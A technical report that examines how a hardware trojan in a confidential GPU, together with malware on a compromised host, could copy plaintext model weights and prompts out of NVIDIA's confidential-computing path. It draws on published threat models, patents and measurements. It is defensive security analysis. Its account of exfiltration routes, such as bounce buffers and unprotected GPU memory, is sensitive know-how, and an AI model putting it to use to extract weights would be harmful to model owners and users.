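# Hardware trojans that copy plaintext model data out of confidential GPUs

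## What are GPU confidential computing and hardware trojans?

Confidential computing uses hardware protections to stop a server's operator from reading the data a customer processes on it. On a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large AI models, it is meant to hide the model and its users' prompts from the company that runs the machine. A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry. If a confidential GPU contained one, the chip could decrypt the data and compute on it as normal while also writing an unencrypted copy to memory that the server's operating system can read. Ordinary malware on the server could then send the copy out, so the trojan itself would not need network access.

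Designers of confidential computing treat the host, meaning the server's operating system, management software and administrators, as hostile, so they already assume it could run the malware this attack uses. But they trust the GPU, which the trojan compromises.

### The data and the machine

A neural network stores its numbers in tensors, which are arrays with any number of dimensions (a list is a one-dimensional tensor, a table a two-dimensional one). The weights are the tensors a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has most of what makes the model valuable. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) puts the parameter count of the largest models at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion. Activations are the intermediate tensors the network computes as it processes a particular input, so they carry information about what a user typed.

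A data-centre GPU holds these tensors in its own memory, separate from the server's main memory. NVIDIA's H100, part of the first GPU generation the company sold with full confidential computing, has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in the same package as the GPU chip. The GPU connects to the CPU over PCIe, the standard link for expansion cards, and to other GPUs over NVLink, NVIDIA's own faster link.

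A GPU moves data by direct memory access (DMA), reading and writing the server's main memory without the CPU copying the bytes. Unrestricted DMA would let any device read all of that memory. An IOMMU (input–output memory management unit) prevents this by checking each address a device tries to access against a table of permitted ones. The hypervisor, the software that divides one physical server into several virtual machines, fills in that table. Because the hypervisor is part of the host, the IOMMU protects the host from a misbehaving GPU but is much less useful against a GPU and a host that work together.

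### Why the GPU has to be trusted

Encryption has long protected data in storage and on the network. Confidential computing also protects data in use, usually with a confidential virtual machine (CVM). The CPU encrypts each CVM's memory with a separate temporary key, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of the H100's confidential mode. The encryption engine sits in the memory controller on the CPU die, so the memory chips hold only ciphertext. The hypervisor can still start, pause or kill the CVM, but it cannot read its data. AMD sells this technology as SEV-SNP and Intel as TDX.

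Devices are normally outside a CVM's protection. Before a CVM sends data through a network card or saves it to a disk, it encrypts the data and puts the ciphertext in a shared buffer, which the device reads by DMA. The device doesn't need the key because it only transfers or stores the data.

Confidential GPUs still compute on unencrypted data. Gu and colleagues write that code and data "must ultimately be in plaintext within the GPU's device memory at runtime". Pattern Labs and Anthropic make the same point about inference (running a trained model), where matrix multiplications need direct access to the values of the inputs and weights and directly produce the outputs. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data, but they judged it not yet mature enough for AI inference at the scale and speed required.

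The literature is less settled on whether the H100 encrypts its own memory. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) lists the H100 among the designs that do, but says the details are unclear. The answer makes little difference for a trojan inside the chip, because the arithmetic units need decrypted numbers either way.

NVIDIA therefore extends the trusted side to include the GPU. The CVM checks a signed report of the GPU's identity and firmware, a step known as attestation, and agrees on encryption keys with the GPU. The two then exchange ciphertext through bounce buffers, which are areas of shared memory, and the GPU decrypts what it receives. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* for a 2026 deployment guide states that any component that can access the KV cache or plaintext weights, prompts, responses or intermediate tensors must be inside the attested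 trust boundary. The KV cache stores earlier results that a language model reuses as it produces each new word.

NVIDIA's product page, *Confidential AI Solutions*, describes a third generation of the technology and a rack that joins 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 CPUs in a single security domain. It also describes a bare-metal mode, in which the model owner operates the whole server and only the infrastructure provider is outside the security boundary. In that mode, the malware that collects the copied data would have to get into software the owner controls, which is probably harder for an attacker than starting from a host that is already assumed to be hostile.

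The trusted computing base (TCB) is the set of components that must behave correctly for a security guarantee to hold. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, divides it into the "manufacturer TCB", which is the chip and the vendor's signed firmware, and the "user-provided TCB", which is the code that runs inside the protected environment. Confidential computing removes the host's operating system, hypervisor and boot firmware from the TCB, so the guarantee depends more on the chip.

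The Confidential Computing Consortium, the field's industry body, argues in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) that protection should begin in the silicon because security "is only as strong as the layers below it". Wang and Oswald point out that, unlike purely cryptographic methods, a hardware-protected environment requires trust in its manufacturer, and that its security is hard for outsiders to analyse or prove.

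### What a hardware trojan is

Engineers describe a hardware trojan by its trigger and its payload. The trigger is the condition that switches the malicious circuit on, though some trojans have none and run all the time. The payload is what the circuit then does, which may be to leak data, corrupt results or disable the chip. In the attack considered here the payload copies plaintext tensors to host-readable memory. Triggers matter to defenders because a circuit that stays dormant during factory tests gives the testers little to observe. (Wang and Oswald use "trojan" in an unrelated sense, for a process that sends data to an accomplice through a covert channel.)

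An attacker could insert a trojan at several points in a chip's production:

- **Design.** Engineers write a chip's logic as source code, buy in finished circuit blocks from other firms, and use design software to turn the result into a physical layout. An insider, a supplier of blocks or an intruder in the company's systems could add circuitry here. This attacker can read the design and knows what each part does.
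- **Fabrication.** A foundry makes the silicon from the layout. Someone there could alter the layout first, but would have to work out from its geometry which wires carry what.
- **Packaging.** A packaging plant mounts the processor and its memory stacks together in one package, where someone could add or substitute a component.

ANSSI lists foundries and equipment makers as possible attackers, but describes them as able to copy the private keys stored in the hardware. The Consortium likewise mentions attacks when a factory generates or injects keys. Stolen keys would let an attacker pass off a fake device as real. An attacker using a trojaned GPU doesn't need stolen keys, because it is a real NVIDIA GPU with its own valid keys and some extra circuitry.

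Malicious firmware could have effects similar to a hardware trojan's, but it is software running on the GPU's internal controllers rather than a change to the circuits. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes two safeguards: the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and hardware blocks any change to that firmware between loading and the next reset. Someone with access to NVIDIA's signing process might get malicious firmware past the signature check, but NVIDIA could then replace it with an update. The signature check examines only code, so it can't detect altered circuits, and a firmware update can't remove them.

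A hardware trojan differs from an ordinary hardware bug mainly in intent. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list accidental flaws that could expose an accelerator's data, such as a way for the CPU to read confidential memory regions or a debugging feature that someone can switch on. They then apply the same list to supply-chain attacks, where "the flaws are planted". A planted flaw may look exactly like a mistake, so investigators who found that a chip leaks data would still not know who, if anyone, intended it.

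A hardware trojan is different from an interposer, a device that an attacker splices into a bus to record the traffic between chips. An interposer records only what crosses the wires, so encrypting the traffic prevents it from reading the data. A trojan is inside the GPU, where it can read data that the GPU has already decrypted.

### What the published threat models leave out

A threat model specifies which attacks a system should withstand. Nertney and Mandakolathur present NVIDIA's threat model for its Hopper and Blackwell GPU generations as two lists.

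| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Software attacks | Sophisticated physical attacks |
| Basic physical attacks | Denial of service |
| Software rollback (a return to older, vulnerable versions) | |
| Cryptographic attacks | |
| Data rollback and replay | |

NVIDIA's earlier whitepaper, which covers only Hopper, gives the same lists. Basic physical attacks include interposers on PCIe and on the server's memory bus. Gu and colleagues' example of a sophisticated attack is opening the chip package to probe the internal wiring or the memory stacks, which they consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

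Neither list includes a trojan in NVIDIA's own silicon. The whitepaper by Nertney and Mandakolathur does discuss a "malicious GPU", but one that accesses another virtual machine or parts of a CVM's memory that it should not. To prevent this, they rely on the IOMMU and on the CPU's rule that devices may access only those CVM pages marked as shared. These controls limit which memory a GPU can access, but they don't protect plaintext that the CVM has deliberately given it. By design, they also let the GPU access the shared pages, which the host can read too.

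The Consortium excludes both invasive attacks on a finished chip and "upstream hardware supply-chain attacks", such as attacks at chip manufacturing time. Hardware trojans fall under the second exclusion. Supply-chain tampering with protected components is in scope only if the change is "gross", such as an added debugging port. NVIDIA describes its goals as aligned with the Consortium's charter, from which we can infer that trojans are probably out of scope for NVIDIA too. ANSSI says that the security of confidential computing in general assumes an uncompromised manufacturer TCB, and it explicitly puts manufacturer and supply-chain attackers, "including state-level ones", out of scope.

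Two NVIDIA statements are relevant to hardware trojans, though neither addresses them directly. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that hardware vendors give customers ways to detect meaningful modification during shipping. This covers a chip after it leaves the factory, but not what happened inside the factory. In August 2025, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, denied in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that NVIDIA GPUs have backdoors or kill switches. China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips contained backdoors, as PC Gamer reported in *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia*. Reber's denial concerns features that NVIDIA might build on purpose. A supplier or an infiltrator could insert a trojan without NVIDIA's knowledge, so even a sincere denial would not rule one out.

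The exclusion has practical reasons. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) mentions extending the threat model to cover physical attacks and tampering in the chip maker's supply chain, but rates this as less likely to happen because it would require new designs for protected environments. The Consortium claims only to make attacks by a platform's operator economically or logically unviable, and concedes that nation states may weigh those costs differently.

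Those attackers matter most for the weights of a very capable model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, which sets five security levels for model weights and reserves the highest for systems that can withstand the most capable nation states. RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at the top two levels. Confidential computing is therefore part of the recommended defence against states, but its threat model excludes an attack that states are among the most likely to be able to carry out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list vendor supply-chain compromise as a risk. Their general remedies for this class of risk are to watch for disclosed vulnerabilities, install patches promptly and, at the highest level, have a dedicated team search for unknown flaws. That search could in principle find a trojan. A patch might then disable the affected part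 of the chip, if the firmware controls it, but could not remove the circuit.

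## What keeps plaintext inside a GPU that works as designed?

A confidential GPU that works as designed exchanges model data with the CPU only as ciphertext. It keeps the decrypted data in the compute protected region (CPR), a part of its memory that the host can't read.

NVIDIA has published only an outline of how this works. Much of the public detail comes from its patents, the open-source parts of its driver, and work by Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University, who reconstructed the H100's confidential mode from the outside. A user who asked about two of the main hardware units on NVIDIA's developer forum, in the thread *About CE and SEC2*, was told that these are "internal naming for silicon primitives" that the company does not document further.

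### Session keys and the units that hold them

Before any model data moves, the CVM and the GPU use a Diffie–Hellman key exchange to agree on a secret that the host doesn't know, even though the host can read every message between them. Each side combines its own private number with a public value from the other, and both get the same result. Someone who records the two public values can't feasibly compute that result. Attestation is meant to stop the host from posing as the GPU during the exchange.

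The exchange follows an industry protocol called SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model). NVIDIA's driver inside the CVM starts the session, and a microcontroller on the GPU answers. The two sides then derive a set of session keys from the shared secret. The list that Gu and colleagues compiled for the H100 comes to 44 keys, which belong to three kinds of unit:

| Unit | Work in confidential mode | Session keys |
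|---|---|---|
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Answers the key exchange, manages the GPU's resources, takes commands from the driver | 6 |
| SEC2, a security microcontroller | Sets up the CPR, signs the attestation report, checks and decrypts commands, erases freed memory | 6 |
| Copy engines | Move data in and out of the CPR, decrypting and encrypting it | 32 |

The H100 has eight logical copy engines with four keys each. On each engine, the driver uses two keys and ordinary applications use the other two. Each pair has one key for data going to the GPU and one for data coming back. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the keys sit in slots the hypervisor can't access, and that they disappear when the CVM shuts down or the GPU resets.

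It is uncertain which controller handles attestation and switches on confidential mode. In a talk, NVIDIA attributed these jobs to the Foundation Security Processor, but in its patents it attributes them to SEC2. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security, because both controllers are inside the trusted boundary. It would matter more to someone inspecting the chip for changes, who would need to know what each circuit is supposed to do.

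### One weight matrix, from the CVM to the GPU

A weight matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers at two bytes each, for example, takes up about 134 megabytes. It starts in the CVM's private memory, where the program can read it as plaintext. *PipeLLM* (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system for speeding up confidential language models, points out that the CPU encrypts this memory against the host, but with a key unrelated to the GPU.

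The program asks CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, to copy the matrix to the GPU. Normally the GPU would fetch the plaintext by DMA, but in confidential mode CUDA encrypts it first. Yang, Sonji and Jog found in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* that the CPU does this encryption in software, using the OpenSSL cryptography library and the CPU's built-in encryption instructions.

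The encryption method is AES-GCM. It takes a 256-bit key, a 96-bit number called the initialization vector (IV), and the plaintext. It produces ciphertext and a short authentication tag.

The key and the IV together generate a stream of random-looking bits, S. AES-GCM combines this stream with the plaintext P by exclusive-or, an operation that flips each bit of P wherever S has a 1:

C = P ⊕ S

If the CVM encrypted two different blocks with the same key and the same IV, it would use the same stream twice. Anyone holding both ciphertexts could then cancel it out:

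C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

An IV must never repeat under one key, because a host that recorded the traffic would learn exactly where the two plaintexts sharing that IV differ, even without the key. NVIDIA prevents repeats by making the IV a counter.

The tag lets the receiver detect tampering. The sender computes it from the ciphertext using the key and IV, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If the host has changed even one bit, the two tags will almost certainly differ and decryption will fail.

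The CVM next puts the ciphertext and tag in a bounce buffer. To create the buffer, the CVM's operating system marks some of its pages as shared, which turns off the CPU's memory encryption for those pages. Yang and colleagues note that the Linux function for this is called `set_memory_decrypted()`. The name can mislead, because only the memory's own encryption is off and the data the CVM stores there is still ciphertext. The host can read, copy, alter or delete that ciphertext, but can't recover the weights without the session key. The protection depends entirely on the CVM and the GPU writing only ciphertext to the buffer.

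A copy engine on the GPU then reads the buffer, decrypts the data, checks the tag and writes the plaintext matrix into the CPR. Tan and colleagues explain that the two sides agree on a starting IV when the system initialises and each adds one to it after every transfer, so the IV is not sent with the data. This also defeats replay attacks, in which the host resends an old, once-valid message, because the GPU's counter has since advanced and the tag check fails.

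Because of the counter, encrypted blocks must reach the GPU in a fixed order. PipeLLM saves time by encrypting data before the GPU needs it. However, a single wrong prediction of what the GPU will need next can make all the later blocks it has prepared unusable, because their IVs no longer match the GPU's count.

NVIDIA's patent application *Confidential computing using parallel processors with code and data protection* (2023) gives an example of dividing the IV's 96 bits. Part of the IV identifies a channel and the rest counts messages, which allows 2⁶⁴ channels per key and 2³² messages (about 4.3 billion) per channel. The two sides have to change keys before the IVs run out. NVIDIA (2025) warns in its release notes that transfers fail once a copy engine has used up its IVs. At that time, the software could not change keys during a session on Blackwell GPUs or in the mode that joins eight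 Hopper GPUs, where users had to restart the CVM to get new keys.

### Computation and the return of results

Once the matrix is in the CPR, the GPU's compute engines read it, multiply it by the activations and write the results back to the CPR. All of this happens in plaintext.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes weights, prompts and activations as protected the entire time, including in GPU memory. On the large data-centre GPUs, the protection in GPU memory is access control. The chip blocks outside requests, but the data is stored as plaintext. Wang and Oswald's survey left it unclear whether the H100 encrypts its own memory, but Yang and colleagues say that it does not. Yin and Wang say the same about the newer B300 in *The Serialized Bridge* (2026). They ran 96,000 chained matrix multiplications on a B300, which took 7.04 seconds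 in confidential mode and 7.03 seconds without it. That is consistent with unencrypted memory, although very fast encryption hardware might give a similar result.

At least one card is an exception. According to NVIDIA's release notes, the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with its memory chips outside the GPU package, encrypts the traffic to those chips.

The H100's memory is unencrypted because, according to Yang and colleagues, designers assume that the memory stacks are safe in the same package as the processor. The connections between them are so small that an attacker is unlikely to be able to insert a trojan there and intercept the data. This argument is good when the attacker has obtained a finished GPU, but much weaker when the attacker is a foundry or packaging plant, which makes those connections.

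Results return by the same path in reverse. For example, after the model computes scores for the next word of a reply, a copy engine encrypts them with the key for outgoing data, using a separate IV counter for that direction, and writes the ciphertext and tag to a bounce buffer. The CVM copies both into its private memory, checks the tag and decrypts the scores.

The weight matrix usually stays on the GPU until the program frees the memory, and SEC2 then overwrites it. Some models are too large to fit in the GPU's memory. Tan and colleagues give the example of OPT-66B, an open model from Meta whose weights need about 132 gigabytes, while the H100 has 80. The program has to keep part of such a model in the CVM's memory and send it to the GPU as needed, so the same matrix may pass through the bounce buffer many times. Each transfer uses a new IV, so the ciphertext is different each time.

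NVIDIA's newer chips can also encrypt the PCIe link itself, which would remove the need for bounce buffers. But the Blackwell systems that Yin and Wang measured in 2026 still used bounce buffers.

### Three barriers on the chip

Encrypting the transfers would achieve little if the host could read GPU memory some other way. The GPU therefore has two firewalls that block outside access, and a rule about what its own circuits may write.

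The PCIe firewall stands between the GPU and the host. Outside confidential mode, the CPU can reach a GPU's memory and control registers through base address registers (BARs), which map both to ranges of ordinary addresses. An administrator could use the BARs to read a customer's data directly. In confidential mode, the firewall blocks all such access to the CPR. A feature called the BAR0 decoupler also hides most control registers, leaving a few visible so that the host can still manage the card.

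Gu and colleagues tested the decoupler by acting as a hostile host. They read the H100's whole 16-megabyte register space four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, first with confidential mode off and then with it on.

| Response to a read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | about 11.8% | 99.78% |
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

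The 0.02% is 1,042 fields. Nobody outside NVIDIA knows what most of them do, and the team asked the company to explain them. A zero could mean either that the firewall is hiding a register or that no register exists at that address. The scan is good evidence that the firewall blocks requests from the host, but it does not test what the GPU might send without a request.

The NVLink firewall does the same job for other GPUs, which can't read the CPR over the fast links between them. When GPUs need to share data, the sender encrypts it and puts it in a small unprotected part of its own memory. The receiver copies the ciphertext and decrypts it into its own CPR. NVIDIA's patent application gives an example in which 95% of GPU memory is protected and 5% is not. On an 80-gigabyte H100 that would leave about 4 gigabytes open. (In the eight-GPU Hopper mode, NVLink traffic is not encrypted at all.)

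A circuit on the GPU may write outside the CPR only if it has encryption hardware and uses it. Compute engines have no encryption hardware, so once one has accessed the CPR, any attempt to access memory elsewhere causes a fault. Programs running on the GPU therefore can't leak weights by writing them to an outside address, whether by accident or on purpose.

That leaves the copy engines to carry the bulk data. According to Gu and colleagues, what they do depends on where the data comes from and where it is going:

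| From | To | What the copy engine does |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the CPR | CPR | Decrypts and checks the tag |
| CPR | Outside the CPR | Encrypts and adds a tag |
| CPR | CPR | May copy plaintext |
| Outside the CPR | Outside the CPR | May copy without encrypting |

A copy engine can thus read plaintext weights and write to memory that the host can read. It also has a legitimate mode that copies data without encrypting it. On a chip that works as designed, the circuit that checks the two addresses prevents this mode from being used on data leaving the CPR. The trojan considered in this report would have to defeat or bypass that check.

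The rule goes back to the A100, the generation before the H100. Microsoft, which worked with NVIDIA on that chip's confidential mode, describes a protected region of memory that allowed only authenticated and encrypted traffic in or out. On the A100, SEC2 decrypted the incoming data and copied it into the region. The H100's copy engines have their own encryption hardware, so they can handle the bulk transfers.

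### What a hostile host can still observe

Gu and colleagues also examined whether data stays protected as it moves between the CVM and the GPU. They assigned one GPU to a CVM on a server with AMD processors and H100 GPUs. They added monitoring code to the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver. For the closed-source parts, they substituted modified libraries that recorded calls to the encryption functions. They also dumped shared memory from the hypervisor, as a malicious host could, and compared their observations with NVIDIA's patents. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

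They identified six paths that data can take:

| Path | What it carries | What the host can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Commands between the driver and the GSP | Management requests and replies, encrypted | Headers, queue positions and memory addresses |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Small blocks of data, encrypted | Timing that hints at a block's size |
| Memory faults | Reports of invalid memory accesses, encrypted | A pointer that changes when a fault occurs |
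| Unified virtual memory | Pages that move automatically between CPU and GPU, and the commands to move them | SEC2's queue pointers and completion signals |
| Memory scrubbing | Signed commands to erase freed memory | The commands and their completion signals |
| CUDA | Weights, user data and GPU programs | Unknown |

The data they found exposed was metadata, meaning information about the transfers rather than their contents. The first path leaked the most. The team decoded 1,588 types of command and found that the contents were encrypted, but each message had a plaintext header. One header field gives the number of pieces in the message, which can be enough to guess the type of command. The host can also change the queue positions, which might make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands. It can't change a command's contents, because the tag check would fail.

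The timing leak is smaller. The team recorded 4,394 transfers through the GSP over the life of one CVM. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so a host could tell large transfers from small ones by timing them. The team suggested making every request take the same time or adding random delays.

SEC2's signals to the driver are exposed because SEC2 can decrypt data and verify signatures but can't encrypt. A host could try to point SEC2 at a list of forged commands, but SEC2 checks signatures and should refuse to run them. The completion signals have no such check, so a host could tamper with the one that tells the driver SEC2 has finished erasing a block of memory.

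The study did not show weights, prompts or other bulk model data leaving the GPU in plaintext by any path. But the team could see least of the path that matters most for weights, because CUDA's runtime and application-side driver are closed-source. The team watched this software fetch keys for SEC2 and the copy engines and call the encryption functions, but could not follow the data from there. They call their account of how CUDA protects weights "reasoned speculation".

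Two performance studies give evidence that data is encrypted as it moves between the CPU and the GPU. When Yin and Wang switched off the CPU's encryption instructions inside the CVM, the rate of transfers to and from the GPU fell from 40.4 to 5.5 gigabytes per second. Such a large drop makes sense only if the CPU is encrypting and decrypting the bulk data. PipeLLM prepares ciphertext in advance and sends it to an unmodified H100, which would not work unless the GPU's copy engines decrypted it with the expected key and IV.

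Together, these results make it very likely that the normal path for weights is encrypted as NVIDIA describes. They provide less evidence about whether the GPU writes anything else. The two performance studies measured transfers the CVM requested, and Gu and colleagues dumped shared memory to examine the command queues. These experiments would not have revealed a second copy of the weights, written in plaintext elsewhere in shared memory, unless someone had looked for it.

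## Which guarantees fail if the GPU itself is malicious?

If the GPU is malicious, confidential computing no longer guarantees that the host can't read the weights and user prompts that the CVM sends to the GPU, or anything the GPU computes from them. Data that stays in the CVM's private memory is still safe, because the CPU controls access to it.

The confidentiality guarantee fails because the GPU holds the plaintext and also contains the circuits that should stop it from leaving. Nothing outside the chip enforces the rule that data may leave the compute protected region (CPR) only as ciphertext. Software in the confidential virtual machine (CVM) can check the results it receives, but not whether the GPU also wrote a copy of the data somewhere else.

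In a guide for companies that build devices for CVMs, Intel (2023) divides the enforcement of security policy between a trusted component on the host and another inside the device, called the device security manager. Once a CVM accepts any part of a device, the CVM's TCB includes that manager, and the device must keep the CVM's data from the hypervisor. The guide covers devices that use the newer TDISP standard, but a GPU that uses bounce buffers has the same responsibility.

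CPUs require similar trust. The engine that encrypts a CVM's memory is on the CPU die, so a trojan there could expose the whole CVM. Using a confidential GPU adds another chip, often from a different company, that can expose the weights by itself.

Other AI accelerators depend on the same assumption. In *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator*, Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2023) describe a confidential mode for a chip made by Graphcore. To trust as little of the supply chain as possible, they assume that attackers control manufacturing and assembly after tapeout, when the finished design goes to the foundry. But they trust the finished chip packages, and assume that no attacker can extract secrets or corrupt data inside them. Their safeguards can therefore handle a factory that loads false firmware or tampers with device keys, but not one that changes the circuits.

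The software in a CVM is easier to check than the chip. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting everyone involved audit the source code of the program that handles the weights. Each party can then compile it and compare the result with the published version. Customers can't check a GPU this way because they can't manufacture a second one for comparison. Even Gu and colleagues, who studied the H100 in detail, could not directly monitor its internal engines.

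*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) makes the general point that attestation alone can't rule out backdoors, so users still have to trust the hardware. Some vendors try to earn that trust with open-source firmware, technical documentation or outside audits. The paper notes that these measures cost money and bring unclear returns, which may discourage vendors from adopting them.

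### What could fail inside the GPU

The GPU could send data out unencrypted. If it sent plaintext in place of a result that the CVM was expecting, the CVM would detect the change because the authentication tag would be wrong. But the tag covers only that message, so checking it would not reveal writes that the CVM did not request.

The GPU could also fail to distinguish its protected memory, the compute protected region (CPR), from unprotected memory. Copy engines have a mode that skips encryption, so the encryption rule works only if the GPU classifies each address correctly. The compute engines can't encrypt, and Gu and colleagues write that the copy engines and the GPU's memory management unit together confine the compute engines to the CPR. If this confinement failed, anything the compute engines wrote outside the CPR would be plaintext.

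Finally, there could be a way out of the chip that the encryption does not cover. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the GPU has encryption engines on all its paths in and out. They also describe connections that NVIDIA restricts or closes:

- The baseboard management controller is a small separate computer that technicians use to manage a server remotely. In confidential mode, the GPU gives it only anonymous information about the card's health.
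- JTAG is an interface that engineers use to debug chips. The GPU disables it in confidential mode.

The GPU itself enforces both restrictions, so they are no more reliable than its encryption. Outsiders would also have trouble finding an undocumented path. Gu and colleagues would probably have missed one that NVIDIA's drivers don't use.

Any one of these failures could expose the weights. The result would be the same for the CVM's owner, but an inspector would need to examine different parts of the chip for each one.

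### Where could the plaintext go?

In this attack, software on the host collects the copy, so the copy is useful to the attacker only if it is in memory that the host can read. The table compares four places where a faulty write could put it.

| Destination | Who can read it | Barriers outside the malicious GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Shared CVM pages, including bounce buffers | The CVM, the GPU and the host | None, because the GPU has to write here to return results |
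| Other host memory | The host | The IOMMU, if the hypervisor has set it to block these addresses |
| Unprotected part of the GPU's own memory | The host, and other GPUs over NVLink | None, because outside access to this memory is normal |
| Another GPU (a peer) | The host can read the peer's unprotected memory, but not its CPR | The peer's own firewalls, which protect only its CPR |

The shared pages are the hardest to protect, because the host can read anything the GPU writes there unless the GPU encrypts it. AMD (2023) notes in a white paper that GPUs, unlike network cards and disks, must help protect the data they exchange with a CVM, so a faulty or misbehaving GPU can expose that data.

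The IOMMU can't stop the host from reading the unprotected part of GPU memory, because it checks requests that come from a device, and here the request would come from the host's CPU. Only the GPU's own rule against putting plaintext there would prevent a leak.

A copy sent to a peer GPU is less of a concern if the peer is uncompromised. In Hopper's eight-GPU mode, for example, all the GPUs belong to the same CVM and already exchange data over unencrypted NVLink connections. The host could not read extra data that arrived in an uncompromised peer's CPR. But GPUs in one server may well come from the same production run, so if one has a trojan, the others may too.

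The table omits the CVM's private memory because the host can't read it. Even if a malicious GPU could write weights there, the collecting software couldn't retrieve them.

### Why doesn't the IOMMU stop this?

The IOMMU limits where a GPU can write in the host's memory, but the hypervisor fills in the IOMMU's tables. According to an Intel white paper on connecting devices to CVMs (2022), some hypervisors use one set of tables for both the CPU and the devices assigned to a virtual machine, so that an address refers to the same memory location for both.

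An honest hypervisor does not give the GPU access to pages it keeps for its own use, so a trojaned GPU's attempt to write weights to one of them fails. On AMD systems, an administrator might also find a record of the attempt in the IOMMU's event log.

If the hypervisor is working with the trojan, it can add an IOMMU table entry that lets the GPU write to the page. The IOMMU then allows the write, as its new settings specify. The hypervisor might not need to change anything, because the tables already have entries for the bounce buffers.

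CPU makers know that a CVM can't rely on a barrier the host controls. *Exploring I/O Support for Virtualization-Based Trusted Execution Environment* (Wu, 2022), a presentation by an Intel engineer, lists the IOMMU as outside the TCB for CVMs that use ordinary devices. Intel's white paper concludes that a CVM needs another trusted component, with settings the hypervisor can't change, to manage a device's memory access.

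Vaswani and colleagues assume that the host can redirect an application's transfers to memory the attacker controls. Their design still protects the data because the chip encrypts it before sending it, but this protection fails if a malicious chip skips the encryption.

#### Keeping the GPU out of the CVM

The CPU also has checks that the hypervisor can't switch off. On AMD processors, the reverse map table records who owns each page of memory, with private pages belonging to the CVM and shared pages counting as the hypervisor's. Both the CPU and the IOMMU check this table before allowing access, and AMD treats a request from an ordinary device as if it came from the untrusted host.

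A compromised hypervisor can't give the GPU access to the CVM's private pages just by changing the IOMMU's settings. If it changes the ownership record of a page in use, the hardware clears a mark on that page which the hypervisor can't restore, and the CVM's next attempt to use the page causes an error. In Intel's TDX, the CPU instead reserves some encryption keys for private memory, and only a trusted Intel module can set them up.

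The CPU's checks keep a malicious GPU out of the CVM's private memory, but they don't keep the GPU's data away from the host. The CPU checks who owns the destination page, but not whether the data is encrypted. It therefore blocks GPU writes to private pages but allows the GPU to write plaintext weights to a shared page, which the GPU has permission to use and the host can read.

Under AMD's implementation of the newer TDISP standard, a CVM can trust a device and let it access private memory directly. AMD's security processor, rather than the hypervisor, records which CVM the device belongs to. The hypervisor still controls one level of the address tables, but ownership checks limit what it can do with them. This better protects the CVM from a malicious hypervisor, but if the CVM trusts a trojaned GPU, that GPU can access private memory it could not reach before.

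### Four combinations of host and GPU

Whether the weights leak depends on both the host and the GPU.

| | Sound GPU | Trojaned GPU |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest host** | No leak | Plaintext may reach host-readable memory, but nobody collects it |
| **Compromised host** | The host gets ciphertext and some metadata | The host can collect plaintext weights and user data |

If the host is honest and the GPU is sound, confidential computing is a precaution. The operator isn't trying to read the data, and would get only ciphertext if it tried. Customers still benefit, because they can't easily tell from outside whether a host is honest.

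Confidential computing is designed for the situation where the host is compromised but the GPU is sound. The attacker can read the bounce buffers, change the IOMMU's tables and interrupt the CVM, but should not be able to recover the weights. Gu and colleagues' experiments broadly support this for the paths they could examine, although they found some exposed metadata.

A trojaned GPU breaks the confidentiality guarantee even if the host is honest and nobody has stolen anything. Plaintext may be in shared pages or in the unprotected part of GPU memory. The IOMMU still keeps the GPU out of the rest of the host's memory, and the copy probably goes no further unless software collects it. But an attacker who later broke into the host could read whatever was still there, and a memory dump made to diagnose a crash might include some of it.

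An attacker with a compromised host and a trojan in the GPU can carry out this attack even if all the CPU's protections work correctly. The attacker does not break AES-GCM or steal the session keys, so replacing either would not help.

The honest-host cases are little comfort because Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that an attacker may have complete control of everything outside the protected environment, through a cyberattack or an insider. A customer who accepts that assumption has to plan for the bottom row of the table, where only the GPU keeps the weights secure.

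### Does this make confidential computing pointless?

If the same attacker has compromised both a server's GPU and its host, the encryption between the CVM and the GPU does almost nothing to protect the weights, because the GPU can leak everything it receives. There is then little reason to use confidential computing on that server.

But the customer usually doesn't know whether the GPU has a trojan, and the attack needs both parts. Let H mean that the host is compromised and T mean that its GPU has a working trojan. Without confidential computing, H alone is enough to expose the weights. With it, and leaving aside other flaws, the attacker needs both:

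P(H and T) ≤ P(H)

For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that the host is compromised and a 1% chance that the GPU has a trojan. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Situation | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|
| No confidential computing | 10% |
| Confidential computing, with H and T independent | 0.1% |
| Confidential computing, with every trojaned GPU in a compromised host | 1% |

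The last row matters because H and T may not be independent. A state that planted a trojan would presumably also try to break into the servers that use the chip. Even so, confidential computing reduces the risk in this example by a factor of ten.

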